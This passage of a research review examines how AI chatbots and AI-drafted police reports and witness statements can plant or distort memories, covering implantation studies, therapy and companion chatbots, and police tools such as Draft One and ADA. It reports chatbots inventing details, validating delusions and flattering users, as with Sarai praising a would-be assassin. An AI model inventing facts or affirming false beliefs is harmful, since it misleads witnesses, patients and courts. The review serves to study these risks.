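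Participants noticed some of the details GPT had made up. One spotted that it had added sounds to a silent video, and had it correct the text. The same person was less sure about other possible additions and said, "I just didn't know how to correct it." According to the researchers, plausible details such as the colour of someone's clothes were harder to reject than obvious mistakes, and people tended to blame their own poor memory. Another participant said that if someone starts with a mistaken idea, GPT "will let you go further down the road". These remarks show how a witness could check the text and still leave in an invented detail, but they don't show how often GPT changed what people remembered.

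### Losing track of whose idea it was

A witness who checks a statement later may need to know which details came from memory and which from the chatbot. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people keep track of this when they work with AI. Each of the 184 participants came up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as ocean plastic waste, half of them alone and half with a chatbot. They then produced a sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot for half. When using the chatbot, participants had to paste in its text and could only delete words from it, so the researchers knew the source of every idea and sentence.

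About a week later, participants saw the 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had not worked on. For each one they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
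| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they later claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time, more often than the 50% expected from random guessing. They were nearly as confident about the source of these ideas (80 out of 100) as about the source of ideas they had developed alone (85). At the end, they overestimated how well they had done by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

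Good scores in the table don't always mean good memory. Participants saw only the sentence, not the original idea, and more than half of them mentioned style as a clue to its source. Someone who recognised their own style and assumed the idea was theirs too would be right whenever the idea and the sentence had the same source, but not otherwise. The results tend to fit this pattern. Using a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, Zindulka and colleagues estimated that people who recognised an item remembered the source of the idea only 39% of the time, compared with 62% for the sentence.

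People were most confused when a chatbot's idea was written in their own words, and a careful witness might produce the same combination by rewriting GPT's draft. Rewriting may make a statement sound more authentic while making it harder for the witness to say which details came from the AI. That would be a serious problem under any rule that requires people to declare what an AI contributed. However, the ideas were about plastic waste and weren't memories of an event, and a witness may be able to check whether a detail comes with a remembered picture or sound.

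### Who supplies the details, when, and with what feedback

ChatCharlie and the misleading police chatbot tested by Chan and colleagues both questioned people about a robbery they had just watched. In the ChatCharlie conversations, every detail of the robbery came from the witness, whereas the police chatbot supplied false details, such as a car. The default GPT had no instructions to mislead but could still bring up a lookout. Whether a chatbot uses a language model therefore matters less than whether it adds details without evidence.

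Some memory aids have to supply details, because people use them to find out what they have forgotten. *REMORA* (2026) describes an assistant for everyday recall that shows the stored evidence behind each answer and doesn't answer when it has no evidence. Users can check the answer against a record instead of judging it by how familiar it feels. A chatbot helping a witness remember an unrecorded robbery has no such evidence to show.

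If witnesses finish their own account before an AI offers any details, investigators can compare later versions with it. But because of retrieval-enhanced suggestibility, the next few minutes are a bad time for the same chatbot to summarise the event or discuss what probably happened. The witness has just learned from the chatbot's questions which details matter, and may absorb its mistakes especially readily.

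Avoiding praise and confirmation removes one source of false confidence, but people can still take silence as approval. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants assumed that their account was right because GPT "didn't say I was wrong after I said it". The guided version that this person used could not check the account. ChatCharlie could not check witnesses' accounts either, and although its script warned them against guessing, it never told them about this limitation.

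## Memories of whole events, and AI used in therapy

Psychologists began testing whether one person could make another remember an entire experience that never took place because of a dispute about therapy.

### Therapists and recovered memories

In the early 1990s, some adults in therapy reported remembering childhood sexual abuse that they had known nothing about before. Their therapists often believed that the mind represses traumatic memories and that patients must recover them to get well. Many memory researchers doubted that repression happens and suspected that therapists were creating some of the memories. *False memories in forensic psychology* lists the techniques therapists have used to recover memories, including hypnosis, direct questions about the supposed trauma, and guided imagery, in which a therapist leads the patient through an imagined scene. Therapists repeated these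 techniques over weeks or even years.

*Memory distrust and imagination inflation* describes the case of Sheri Storm, who after months of therapy remembered her father abusing her and people forcing her to take part in satanic rituals. Other patients of her therapist had similar memories. Storm later concluded that the abuse had never happened. Many people who have withdrawn claims like hers say their therapists suggested that they had been abused and had repressed the memories, according to *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse*, a review of the research.

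A retraction doesn't prove that a memory was false, because people can take back a true accusation under pressure. Decades later, there is often no independent record of what happened. Researchers therefore needed experiments in which they knew the event was invented.

Some therapists still report that clients recover memories during therapy. *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs* cites a recent Irish survey in which 15 talking therapists, 41% of those surveyed, reported this.

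### Getting lost in a shopping centre

In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to persuade 24 people that they had once got lost in a shopping mall as young children. Six of them reported full or partial memories of it. Loftus and Pickrell presented this as proof that implantation was possible, not as an estimate of how often it would work. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 people and a clearer definition of a memory. Their procedure closely followed the original:

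1. A parent or other older relative supplied true stories from the participant's childhood and described a typical family shopping trip. The relative also confirmed that the participant had never got lost in a shopping centre. The team excluded 63 people whose relatives said they might have.
2. The researchers used the shopping details to write a false story. In one version, the participant, aged five, ran ahead to the sweets aisle of a named shop, lost their mother and cried until an elderly woman helped.
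3. Participants read the false story as the third of four, all supposedly from their relative, and wrote down what they remembered of each.
4. One to two weeks later, a researcher interviewed them by video for 20 to 30 minutes. Interviewers were friendly but pushed for detail, with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you".
5. After another one to two weeks, a second interview covered the same events. Participants then said whether they remembered each one and, if not, whether they believed it had happened.
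6. The interviewer revealed that one story was false and asked which it was.

The researchers judged that 15% of people had a false memory in the written answers, 19% in the first interview and 35% in the second. One participant, who had previously remembered nothing, described running down some stairs into a shop and meeting an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt. The participant seemed surprised to remember the skirt.

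The false memories were weaker than the true ones. People who reported a false memory rated its clarity at 3.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for real events, and were much less willing to testify about it in court. When all participants were told that one story was false, 85% correctly identified it, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Only 18 or 19 people chose wrongly, so at least 24 of the 43 judged to have a false memory must have picked the invented story.

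Other teams have implanted different events and counted false memories by different criteria. In *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) therefore had raters reread the reports of 423 participants using one set of criteria. The raters looked at whether people said they remembered the event, accepted the suggestion, added details of their own, described images or emotion, and told a coherent story without rejecting the event. They classified 30.4% of participants as having false memories and another 23% as accepting the event to some degree.

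The rate rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included personal details and an exercise in imagining the event, but no photograph of it. The higher rate without a photograph is surprising, because a doctored photograph looks like strong evidence. A photograph may leave people less to imagine, or its details may clash with what they know. AI-generated childhood photographs would therefore not necessarily be more effective than a story.

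### How many of these were memories?

Brewin and Andrews reviewed implantation studies and estimated that 47% of participants had some experience of recollecting the false event, but only 15% were likely to have a full memory of it that they held with confidence.

The choice of criteria for what counts as a false memory can more than double the reported rate. In a 2015 experiment, researchers pressed students to remember committing a crime as teenagers, using long pauses, claims of irrefutable evidence and guided imagery. They reported that 70% of those students formed false memories. Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2018) applied two established sets of criteria to the same data and got 26% and 30%. These rates were lower because many students had accepted the story or speculated about it without appearing to remember it.

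The same two critics, Andrews and Brewin, later reanalysed the Irish transcripts in *Lost in the Mall?*. They checked which of six suggested details, such as being lost, crying and meeting an elderly woman, each supposed memory contained. On average, people explicitly recalled fewer than two. Among those with "full" memories, 20% did not recall being lost at all, and among those with "partial" memories, 58% did not. About half also described something that might really have happened to them, such as getting lost in a different place. After excluding doubtful cases step by step, Andrews and Brewin were left with a false-memory rate of 4%.

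| Way of counting the same 123 people | Share |
|---|---|
| Said they remembered the event or believed it had happened | 66% |
| Researchers judged that they had a full or partial memory | 35% |
| Said they remembered it | 14% |
| Researchers judged that they had a full memory | 8% |
| Left after Andrews and Brewin's exclusions | 4% |

Loftus and colleagues replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* that false memories normally contain pieces of real ones, so a real experience in someone's account doesn't make the account true. They have a point, because someone who once got lost in a park and now remembers it happening in a particular supermarket has a false memory of the supermarket, even if the fear is real. Murphy and Greene (2025) also defended the replication, in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*. According to Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025), in *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*, Murphy and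 Greene objected that one of the six details was the child's age, which nobody with a full memory had mentioned. People telling a story about their childhood often leave out their age.

The 4% figure is probably too strict, but the critics are right that 35% overstates how many people came to remember the event. The fairest single figure for this procedure seems to be the 14% who said they remembered it, although some of them may really have got lost.

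Even that figure overstates the effect of the interviews. Of the 17 people who said at the end that they remembered getting lost, eight had already reported a memory in their first written answers, after just reading a relative's supposed story. Of the 105 who had reported none at that stage, only nine (about 9%) said they remembered it after two interviews. This matters for AI because a chatbot could easily conduct the interviews, but supplying a relative's testimony would be harder.

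### From shopping centres to abuse

Getting lost is a more common childhood fear than abuse, and easier to picture. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, argue that implantation studies make false memories of abuse seem much more common than they are. The experimenters give participants a ready-made false story, attribute it to a trusted relative and place it among true ones. Participants have no reason to suspect a trick and nothing to lose by agreeing, whereas someone who alleges abuse may lose their family, and investigators and lawyers will question their account.

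Implausible events are also harder to implant. In one study, nobody formed a false memory of having an enema as a child. The interviewer was a sibling instead of a trained researcher, which may have lowered the rate too.

But an event that seems implausible at first can come to seem likely. Scoboria and colleagues note that a sizeable minority of American students think they could have suffered childhood abuse that they don't remember. A therapist who explains a patient's anxiety as a sign of repressed trauma can make the idea more plausible still, and has months to do it, whereas the Irish researchers had two interviews. We therefore can't conclude from the experiments that false memories are either common or rare in therapy. The experiments do show that suggestion can produce memories of events that never happened, and accounts such as Storm's suggest that these have included memories of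 abuse.

### No experiment has tried this with a chatbot

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a chatbot can implant a memory of a whole autobiographical event. The closest is the robbery-video experiment by Chan and colleagues, which planted only details. Its 36.4% is a share of answers, so it isn't directly comparable to the 35% from Ireland, which is a share of people.

A chatbot could easily deliver the Irish interviewers' prompts and repeat them for as long as the user kept talking, but it would have more trouble explaining how it knew about the event. Participants believed the shopping-centre story partly because it seemed to come from their mother. A chatbot has no such witness, but it could falsely tell a user, "You mentioned last month that you once got lost in a shop." Many chatbots now store details from earlier conversations, so the user might well accept this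 and assume they had forgotten both the event and the conversation about it.

Researchers could test this by using the Irish procedure with a chatbot interviewing some participants and a person interviewing the others. No one has done so yet, so the evidence on AI and memories of whole events is indirect.

### Osler's argument about remembering with AI

In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) argues that people can hallucinate *with* a chatbot when they rely on it to help them remember and make sense of their lives. Osler thinks the usual worry about AI "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots produce, is too narrow.

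The argument starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking and remembering can extend across a person and their tools. Its best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps the addresses he needs in a notebook. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that the notebook functions as his memory and should count as part of his mind. Osler replaces the notebook with a chatbot that has learned Otto's favourite places in New York. One day the chatbot lists a nonexistent "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" among them. If it also generates a picture of Otto standing in the museum, he may come to remember a visit in some detail. In Osler's view, the false memory belongs to the process that Otto and the chatbot form together.

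The error can also start with the user. Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle in 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his companion chatbot, Sarai, that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. Osler argues that a chatbot like this acts as both a tool that helps a person develop an idea and a companion that gives them the sense that someone else shares it.

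Osler argues that better fact-checking would not fully solve this, because a chatbot depends on users for information about their lives. A chatbot that can look up whether a museum exists still can't look up how someone's mother treated them or who was at fault in a family argument.

That last point is the strongest part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on any theory of the mind. Distributed cognition matters less here because it changes what we call a memory but doesn't predict what Otto will remember. We could test this by taking away his phone for a week and then asking him about the museum. If he describes the entrance hall, he has a false memory of the kind psychologists study, whereas if he has nothing to say, only his external record was wrong. Osler's argument explains how such a false memory could form, but not how often this would happen.

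We can't tell from Chail's case either. Doctors judged that he had psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, and the published exchanges concern his identity and plans, not a memory of something that had happened to him. Osler suggests that Sarai helped turn his beliefs into action, but presents this as speculation.

### A memoir full of invented scenes

To give people false memories of their own lives, an AI has to produce false stories that suit them. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) shows how readily an AI does this. Heather Renze, a professional author, used ChatGPT to draft a gift book of 366 short daily entries, each built around a first-person memory from her life. An AI auditor later compared the central scene of each entry with her memoirs, talks and other records, and Renze settled four disputed points herself.

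| Verdict on the scene | Entries |
|---|---|
| Her records supported it | 12 |
| Real setting or person, invented scene | 227 |
| No support in her records | 108 |
| Her records contradicted it | 19 |

The main result, that 354 of the 366 scenes failed verification, is less bad than it sounds. The models had received a template, two example entries and a quotation for each day, but not Renze's records, so they could do little except invent the memories. Some scenes may also be true but missing from the records, so the audit showed only the 19 contradictions to be false. An AI assigned the verdicts, which means the study partly relies on one model to judge others. Two further AI raters each checked 60 entries and agreed that almost all failed, but they often disagreed about the type of failure.

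A follow-up with newer models is more informative about current practice. Renze had models from OpenAI and Anthropic write entries for 60 of the days using the original instructions, and none of the scenes passed. When the OpenAI model also received relevant excerpts from her records and instructions to use only supported material, 10 of 60 scenes passed, but most still went beyond the facts it was given.

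The most common failure was an invented scene involving a real employer or city, which resembles the method used to implant false memories. Murphy and colleagues also added an invented event to details about a real shop and a real family. Some of Renze's entries described a car accident in adulthood, but her real accident happened when she was a teenager. A reader who had been in a real crash could easily come to remember it wrongly.

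Renze did not test whether reading the entries changed what she remembered. Her audit is therefore evidence that AI produces false material that people could adopt as memories, but not of how much they would adopt. She also had two memoirs and years of talks to check the entries against, which most people do not have.

### Reports from users and their families

Rolling Stone's *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies* collects accounts from people whose partners or relatives had become absorbed in conversations with chatbots. In one, a woman called Kat said her former husband told her AI had helped him recover a repressed memory of a babysitter trying to drown him when he was a toddler. He also believed he was statistically the luckiest man on Earth and that somebody was watching him.

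The story is second-hand, and the published account includes no transcript of the conversation. The account doesn't establish whether a babysitter tried to drown him, whether he or the chatbot first raised the idea, or whether he pictured the event or only believed it had happened. His other beliefs suggest that he was unwell, and if so, he might have reached the same conclusion without a chatbot.

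*“You’re not crazy,” the chatbot reassured the young woman* (2026), an article from the University of California, San Francisco, describes another case, in which doctors had access to the chat logs. After several days of little sleep and heavy chatbot use, a woman became convinced that her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could not replace him or download his consciousness. But it also listed traces of his past online activity, said that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging, and assured her that she wasn't crazy.

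She had formed a false belief about her brother's past, but nothing in the account suggests that she remembered an event that hadn't happened. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist not involved in her care, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot probably wasn't the only cause of her psychosis, though its replies seemed to reinforce her delusions. He said chatbots have "no epistemic independence" from the user, meaning that they have no independent grasp of reality to check the user's claims against.

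Other people discuss real memories with a chatbot and develop false beliefs about something else. A man told CBS News that he had asked ChatGPT for parenting advice and ended up discussing his childhood trauma. The chatbot adopted what he called a motherly tone, and he felt that he was healing for the first time. It also told him that he had discovered a new way to train AI, and he believed it. He does not appear to have questioned his memories of the trauma.

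Case reports like these can alert researchers to a possible harm, but they can't show how common it is, because journalists and doctors hear about the conversations that go wrong. Some of the many people who use chatbots will become delusional while using one whether or not it contributes, and nobody has compared them with similar people who don't use chatbots.

### What therapy and companion chatbots could add

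People already use chatbots for much of what they might bring to a therapist. In interviews for the study *It happened to be the perfect thing*, many of these users said therapy was too expensive, unavailable or unhelpful. A 60-year-old American used the chatbot Pi to prepare for therapy sessions and found it gave him "much more clarity". In a case like his, a patient could repeat a chatbot's suggestion to the therapist as part of their own account, and the therapist might not know to ask where it came from.

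Several features of these conversations, including repetition, match the conditions under which implantation worked best. Drouin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers suggested unusual childhood events to 51 students, such as spilling a punch bowl on the bride's parents at a wedding. Nobody recalled the false event in the first interview, but about 18% did in the second and 25% in the third. A companion chatbot might return to the same subject every evening for a year.

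Users of a companion chatbot also volunteer personal details, such as which shop their family used, that experimenters had to get from relatives. A lawsuit described in Futurism's *Mirror Mirror* alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature stored information about a user, Austin Gordon, and referred to it in order to create deeper intimacy. In chat logs, ChatGPT brings up earlier conversations about his childhood. The suit concerns Gordon's death by suicide and does not claim that he had false memories, but the case shows how personal the stored material can be.

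People also use chatbots to feel closer to the dead. *Remember You* (2026) studied how people use "deadbots", chatbots that imitate someone who has died, to reconstruct memories of that person. If a deadbot invented a holiday in the voice of someone's mother, it would resemble the relative's testimony in the shopping-centre experiments much more closely than anything an ordinary chatbot could say.

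A chatbot can easily provide guided imagery, since it only has to ask someone to close their eyes and picture a scene. Imagery alone seems to have little effect. Brewin and Andrews found that people who imagined a childhood event became slightly more confident that it had happened, but still thought it probably hadn't. The 46.1% rate came from combining an imagination exercise with personal details and a story that supposedly came from the family.

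Validation may matter most because users expect it. The psychologist Erin Westgate told Rolling Stone that conversations with chatbots resemble talk therapy, which helps people reframe their stories. But a good therapist tries to steer patients away from harmful or untrue stories, while a chatbot has no such concern for its users, and its sycophancy makes this worse.

In an invented example, someone tells a chatbot that they panic in lifts. The chatbot replies that such fears often go back to an early experience the mind has blocked out, and invites them to picture being shut in somewhere as a child. They picture a cupboard in their grandparents' house. The chatbot says that it took courage to face this and asks who closed the door. It has introduced the assumption that something happened, and then treated an imagined scene as a memory. A search for planted details would find nothing, because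 the cupboard and the grandparents' house came from the user.

A saved chat log would at least show what the user and chatbot said, and in what order. In the 1990s, families and courts often had to rely on what patient and therapist later said about their sessions. An investigator with the log could see whether the user mentioned a cupboard before or after the chatbot asked them to imagine one.

### Suggestion and disbelief

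Recent rules mostly concern whether AI should provide therapy at all. In November 2025, the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory warning people not to rely on chatbots as a substitute for care from a qualified professional. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional. It also bars therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, though they may use it for administrative work. The law sets no standard for asking about the past or responding to a recovered memory, and it does little about general-purpose chatbots that don't claim to offer therapy, even if people use them to talk about their childhoods.

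Guidance for human clinicians addresses the problem more directly. *Questioning the recovery of dissociated traumatic memories under psilocybin* is a commentary on patients who reported new memories of trauma during treatment with psilocybin, a psychedelic drug. It advises clinicians neither to confirm nor to dismiss such a memory without outside evidence. Confirming it may strengthen a false memory, and open scepticism can also harm the patient, for instance by damaging their trust in the therapist.

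For real victims, disbelief may be the greater danger. Szojka and colleagues cite an estimate that half of the children in substantiated abuse cases at first deny the abuse when asked. They argue that false denials probably obstruct justice far more than accusations based on false memories. A person who tells a chatbot about abuse may never have told anyone before, and a reply about how unreliable memory is could persuade them not to tell anyone again.

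The research on implantation gives no reason to doubt someone who has always remembered being abused and mentions it for the first time to a chatbot, because the memory did not come from the chatbot. The research applies much more strongly to someone who had no such memory until an AI suggested that their symptoms pointed to hidden trauma and asked them to imagine what it might have been.

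## AI in police work and witness statements

Police officers can be witnesses, and some now read an AI's account of an incident before they write their own. Other officers use AI to write statements that victims then read and sign. Both practices show an AI-written version of events to someone whose memory may later be used as evidence.

### Software that drafts reports and statements

The best-known product is Draft One, from the body-camera company Axon. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains the process. When an officer stops recording, the system uploads and transcribes the audio, and about five minutes later the officer can request a draft. They enter the type of incident and choose a length, from about 200 to 800 words. The software then uses the transcript to suggest details to add, which the officer can type or dictate. A language model turns all this into a first-person narrative,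 with bracketed placeholders where information is missing. The officer edits the draft and types their name under a statement that it is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events".

Draft One can't describe the smell of alcohol on a driver's breath unless somebody mentions it, so Axon advises officers to narrate what they notice. Draft One can also pick up unrelated sounds. In Heber City, Utah, a draft described an officer turning into a frog because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026).

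Other products analyse body-camera video as well as audio. One of them, Code Four, drafts reports for about 165 law enforcement agencies. Video could supply details that nobody said aloud, but it also gives the software more to miss or misinterpret, as in the accident summaries that left out the collision.

More police departments are using AI to help write reports, though some have tried it and stopped. *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) describes a small but increasing number of Michigan departments with such software. Techdirt reports that Manchester, New Hampshire, the first department to test Draft One, dropped it in 2024. Anchorage, Alaska, decided not to keep it after a three-month trial.

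Hertfordshire Constabulary in England has tested using AI to write witness statements. In *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) studied the first version of the tool, ADA. An officer interviewed a domestic abuse victim by video, and ADA transcribed the conversation and wrote a statement in the victim's voice. The officer corrected it, and the victim read and signed it. A UK government factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence*, lists transcribing witness statements among the tasks AI can support. But in August 2026 the compliance company VinciWorks reported that police had been told to pause AI-generated court statements (*Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements*).

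A person still asks the questions in all of these systems. No police force appears to have published a trial in which a generative chatbot interviewed real witnesses about a crime. ChatCharlie's witnesses were volunteers who had watched a video.

### Why saving time matters for accuracy

Police departments buy this software mainly to save time. Axon advertises a Colorado department's claim that Draft One cut report writing by 82%, but Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that the figure came from officers' own estimates. In *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial in Manchester, the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues found no improvement in speed, though most of the officers still thought the software was faster. In Hertfordshire, ADA added an estimated 18.5 minutes per incident, although officers were still learning to use it and helping to develop it.

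Corrections took up much of the time that officers were expected to save. Anchorage's deputy chief said the same of Draft One, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. An officer who skims the draft will finish early, but checking every sentence against the recording may save no time, so departments that expect large savings are in effect expecting officers to check less.

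### From a draft to a memory

SmarterArticles gives an example of an error that would be easy to miss. A suspect reaches *toward* his waistband, but the draft has him reaching *into* it, which makes it sound as though he was going for a gun.

Suppose the officer saw the movement for half a second. If they clearly remember the hand stopping short, they will correct the sentence. But if they remember only that the man's hand went to his waist, which fits both versions, they may picture the hand going in as they read and sign the report without changing the sentence. Months later, they reread the report before the trial and testify that the man reached into his waistband. They aren't lying, and they may see it happening when they think back.

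Evidence law can give extra weight to a document made soon after an event. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a lawyer may read out a record of something a witness no longer remembers well if the witness "made or adopted" it while the matter was fresh in their memory and it accurately reflects what they knew. In England and Wales, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 allows witnesses to refresh their memory from a document they made or verified earlier. Both rules treat an early document as more reliable than a later memory, which makes sense if the document came from the witness's memory. An officer who signs an AI draft the same evening has arguably adopted or verified it, even if a language model supplied the crucial word.

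Writing an account before seeing the draft would preserve what the officer remembered unaided. Delene Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020), in *Law and (rec)order*, tested a similar idea with body-camera footage. They fitted 97 students with chest-mounted cameras and showed them a simulated theft. Watching the footage later made the students' accounts more complete and accurate, but students who had already written an account also deleted some true details because the camera hadn't captured them. If people delete correct details to match a genuine recording, they may well do the same to match a fluent draft presented as based on one. Keeping the first account on file would at least preserve those details.

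Draft One comes close to collecting such an account when it asks officers for additional details. However, Axon does not store what they type or dictate then, so their own words remain only as part of the model's narrative. The software also shows its suggestions first. If a suggestion were based on something that hadn't happened, it would work as a leading question. Officers who follow Axon's advice and describe events aloud on camera leave an independent record, but probably only of what they had time to mention.

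### Checking a draft against memory

An officer in the Hertfordshire pilot thought a final statement should never misrepresent the witness, because it "goes through two checks", one by the officer and one by the witness. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird were less confident. They noted that spotting invented details depends partly on the interviewer's memory, and took these examples from the project's error log:

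| What ADA wrote | What the interview contained |
|---|---|
| "she is a woman of average height and brown hair" | No description |
| He "has a known history of violence" | Nothing about this |
| The weather was clear and "there were no obstructions to my view" | None of these details |
| The threat came about two weeks ago, "around 18:00" | No time |

The third is especially worrying because English courts consider visibility and obstructions when judging whether an identification is reliable, and ADA had added a good view that the witness never claimed to have had. A victim who doesn't remember the weather might accept this sentence, because clear weather is plausible and the rest of the police document is about her own life.

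Suppose a draft contains ten invented details. The reader clearly remembers the facts behind four of them and corrects those, but leaves the other six, which concern things the reader never noticed or has half forgotten. The review makes the document more accurate, but the remaining errors are the ones the reader can't check against memory and is most likely to absorb. Neuroscience News reports that Sim, Eiger and Kohno drew a similar lesson from their road-sign experiment, warning that AI mistakes can distort the memory of the "human in the loop" who is supposed to correct them.

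Axon offers optional settings that force officers to engage with a draft. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that an international spy network consisted of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Removing them shows that someone has read the text, but an officer can do this without considering whether other details are accurate, such as whether the suspect's hand went into his waistband. Another setting requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moved words count as changes, so an officer could meet the 10% requirement on a 400-word draft by moving 40 words to another paragraph. A more useful default setting blocks Draft One for felonies and for incidents that led to an arrest, though departments can switch it off.

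Supervisors also check reports, but they usually weren't at the scene. In *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report* (2026), Ian Adams and colleagues had 92 experienced supervisors assess 80 reports from the earlier trial, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The supervisors could not tell which ones involved AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate and less complete, but approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the difference in accuracy would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

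These ratings measure how accurate a report seemed, since the reviewers judged the text. The accuracy result (p = 0.038) would also lose statistical significance under a strict adjustment for the six qualities they rated. Axon's *Draft One* quality study, run with outside experts, was more favourable. It found better terminology and coherence, and similar completeness, neutrality and objectivity, but its published summary doesn't mention accuracy. Neither study shows that supervisors can catch a false detail in a plausible report, and it's hard to see how they could without checking the recording.

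Where a recording exists, the obvious remedy is to check it. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK workshop where people from policing, government, industry and universities tried out AI tools. For video summaries, participants strongly preferred time-stamped bullet points to polished narratives. A time stamp lets the reader go straight to the relevant moment, and a plain list is less likely to add motives or join events into a story. But by default, new user roles in Axon's evidence system can use Draft One and read transcripts without access to video playback. An officer with only those permissions could check the AI-written draft only against a machine-written transcript.

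An audio recording of an interview can prove that a victim never mentioned the weather, but it can't show whether her description of the assault is right. Investigators can usually judge that only from her memory and whatever other evidence they can find.

### No confirmed case of a distorted memory

No published case appears to show that an AI-written report or statement changed what an officer or witness remembered. The frog and the made-up details from ADA were errors in documents, and people caught them.

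Ogbonna and colleagues cite a case from January 2026, when the chief constable of West Midlands Police apologised for an AI error that had helped to justify a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv football fans. The case shows that human review can miss AI errors even when a lot is at stake, but it did not involve anyone recalling an event they had witnessed.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that memories are safe, because such a case would be very hard to recognise. An investigator would need an account from before the person saw the draft, the draft itself, later testimony that repeated its error, and independent proof of what happened. Departments rarely have the earlier account and often lack the draft. In July 2025 the EFF concluded that there was no meaningful way to audit Draft One. Axon has since added an option to keep original drafts, but it is off by default. Many errors may also never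 reach cross-examination. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that police reports influence detention decisions and plea bargains, which can settle a case without a trial.

We should compare AI drafts with statements written by police officers, not with exact accounts of what witnesses remember. In 2021, officers wrote most witness statements in England and were not required to record the conversation, according to Jacques (2021), in *Police should use BWV cameras to record witness statements, urges report*. Officers can also mishear things, tidy up a story or add a detail.

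Walley and Glasspoole-Bird compare an officer's statement with ADA's version of the same interview. The officer's statement says the abuser knocked the phone out of the victim's hand during an emergency call, while ADA's says he took it and ended the call. They don't establish which is right. The AI process produced a recording that could settle what the victim said, which an unrecorded interview would not. A force could get the same benefit by recording every interview and letting officers write the statements, and it would avoid the weather details that the AI invented.

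### Rules for police reports

California's law is the more demanding of the two state laws discussed here. Senate Bill 524 created section 13663 of the California Penal Code, in force since January 2026. It requires police agencies to have a policy requiring any report written with AI to name the program and state that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. Agencies must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on. Only the final report counts as the officer's statement.

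The first draft is valuable because a defence lawyer can see what the officer changed. But it doesn't show why the officer left a sentence unchanged. The officer may have remembered the event that way, or may have had no memory to check the sentence against. An account written before the draft would help to distinguish the two, but the law doesn't require one.

It also seems to cover very little of what happens to other witnesses. Its definition of AI refers to systems that draft police narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, and an "official report" is one the officer signs. So a chatbot that questioned a robbery victim would apparently fall outside it.

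Utah's 2025 law, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, applies to police reports and other law enforcement records. Section 53-25-902 of the Utah Code requires agencies to have a policy on generative AI. Records made with generative AI must contain a disclaimer and a certification that the author has checked them for accuracy. Unlike California's law, Utah's does not require keeping the first draft. A 2026 bill, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, would have made agencies publish their safeguard settings, including whether they insert deliberate errors. It passed the state Senate without opposition but died in the House that March, according to FastDemocracy.

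### Rules for witness evidence

Some courts have gone beyond requiring disclosure and banned certain uses of AI. Since February 2025, a Supreme Court of New South Wales practice note, SC Gen 23, has barred people from using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements, or to strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. The statement must also disclose that nobody used AI in these ways. Plain transcription is still allowed, so ADA's transcript would probably be acceptable under such a rule, but the statement it wrote from the transcript would not.

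English civil procedure rules require witness statements to be in the witness's own words where practicable. Practice Direction 57AC, which covers trial statements in the Business and Property Courts, states that memory is malleable and that people may not notice when it changes. Lawyers preparing these statements must try not to influence the witness's recollection. In 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, consulted on whether such statements should carry a declaration that AI had not generated their content.

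These are rules for civil cases, but police statements in England are also supposed to reflect the witness's own words. ADA's drafts often used different words. One included "insidious", which the officer knew the victim had not said. Unfamiliar wording can sound wrong in court, and it can also change the meaning, as "smashed" did in the experiments on car accidents.

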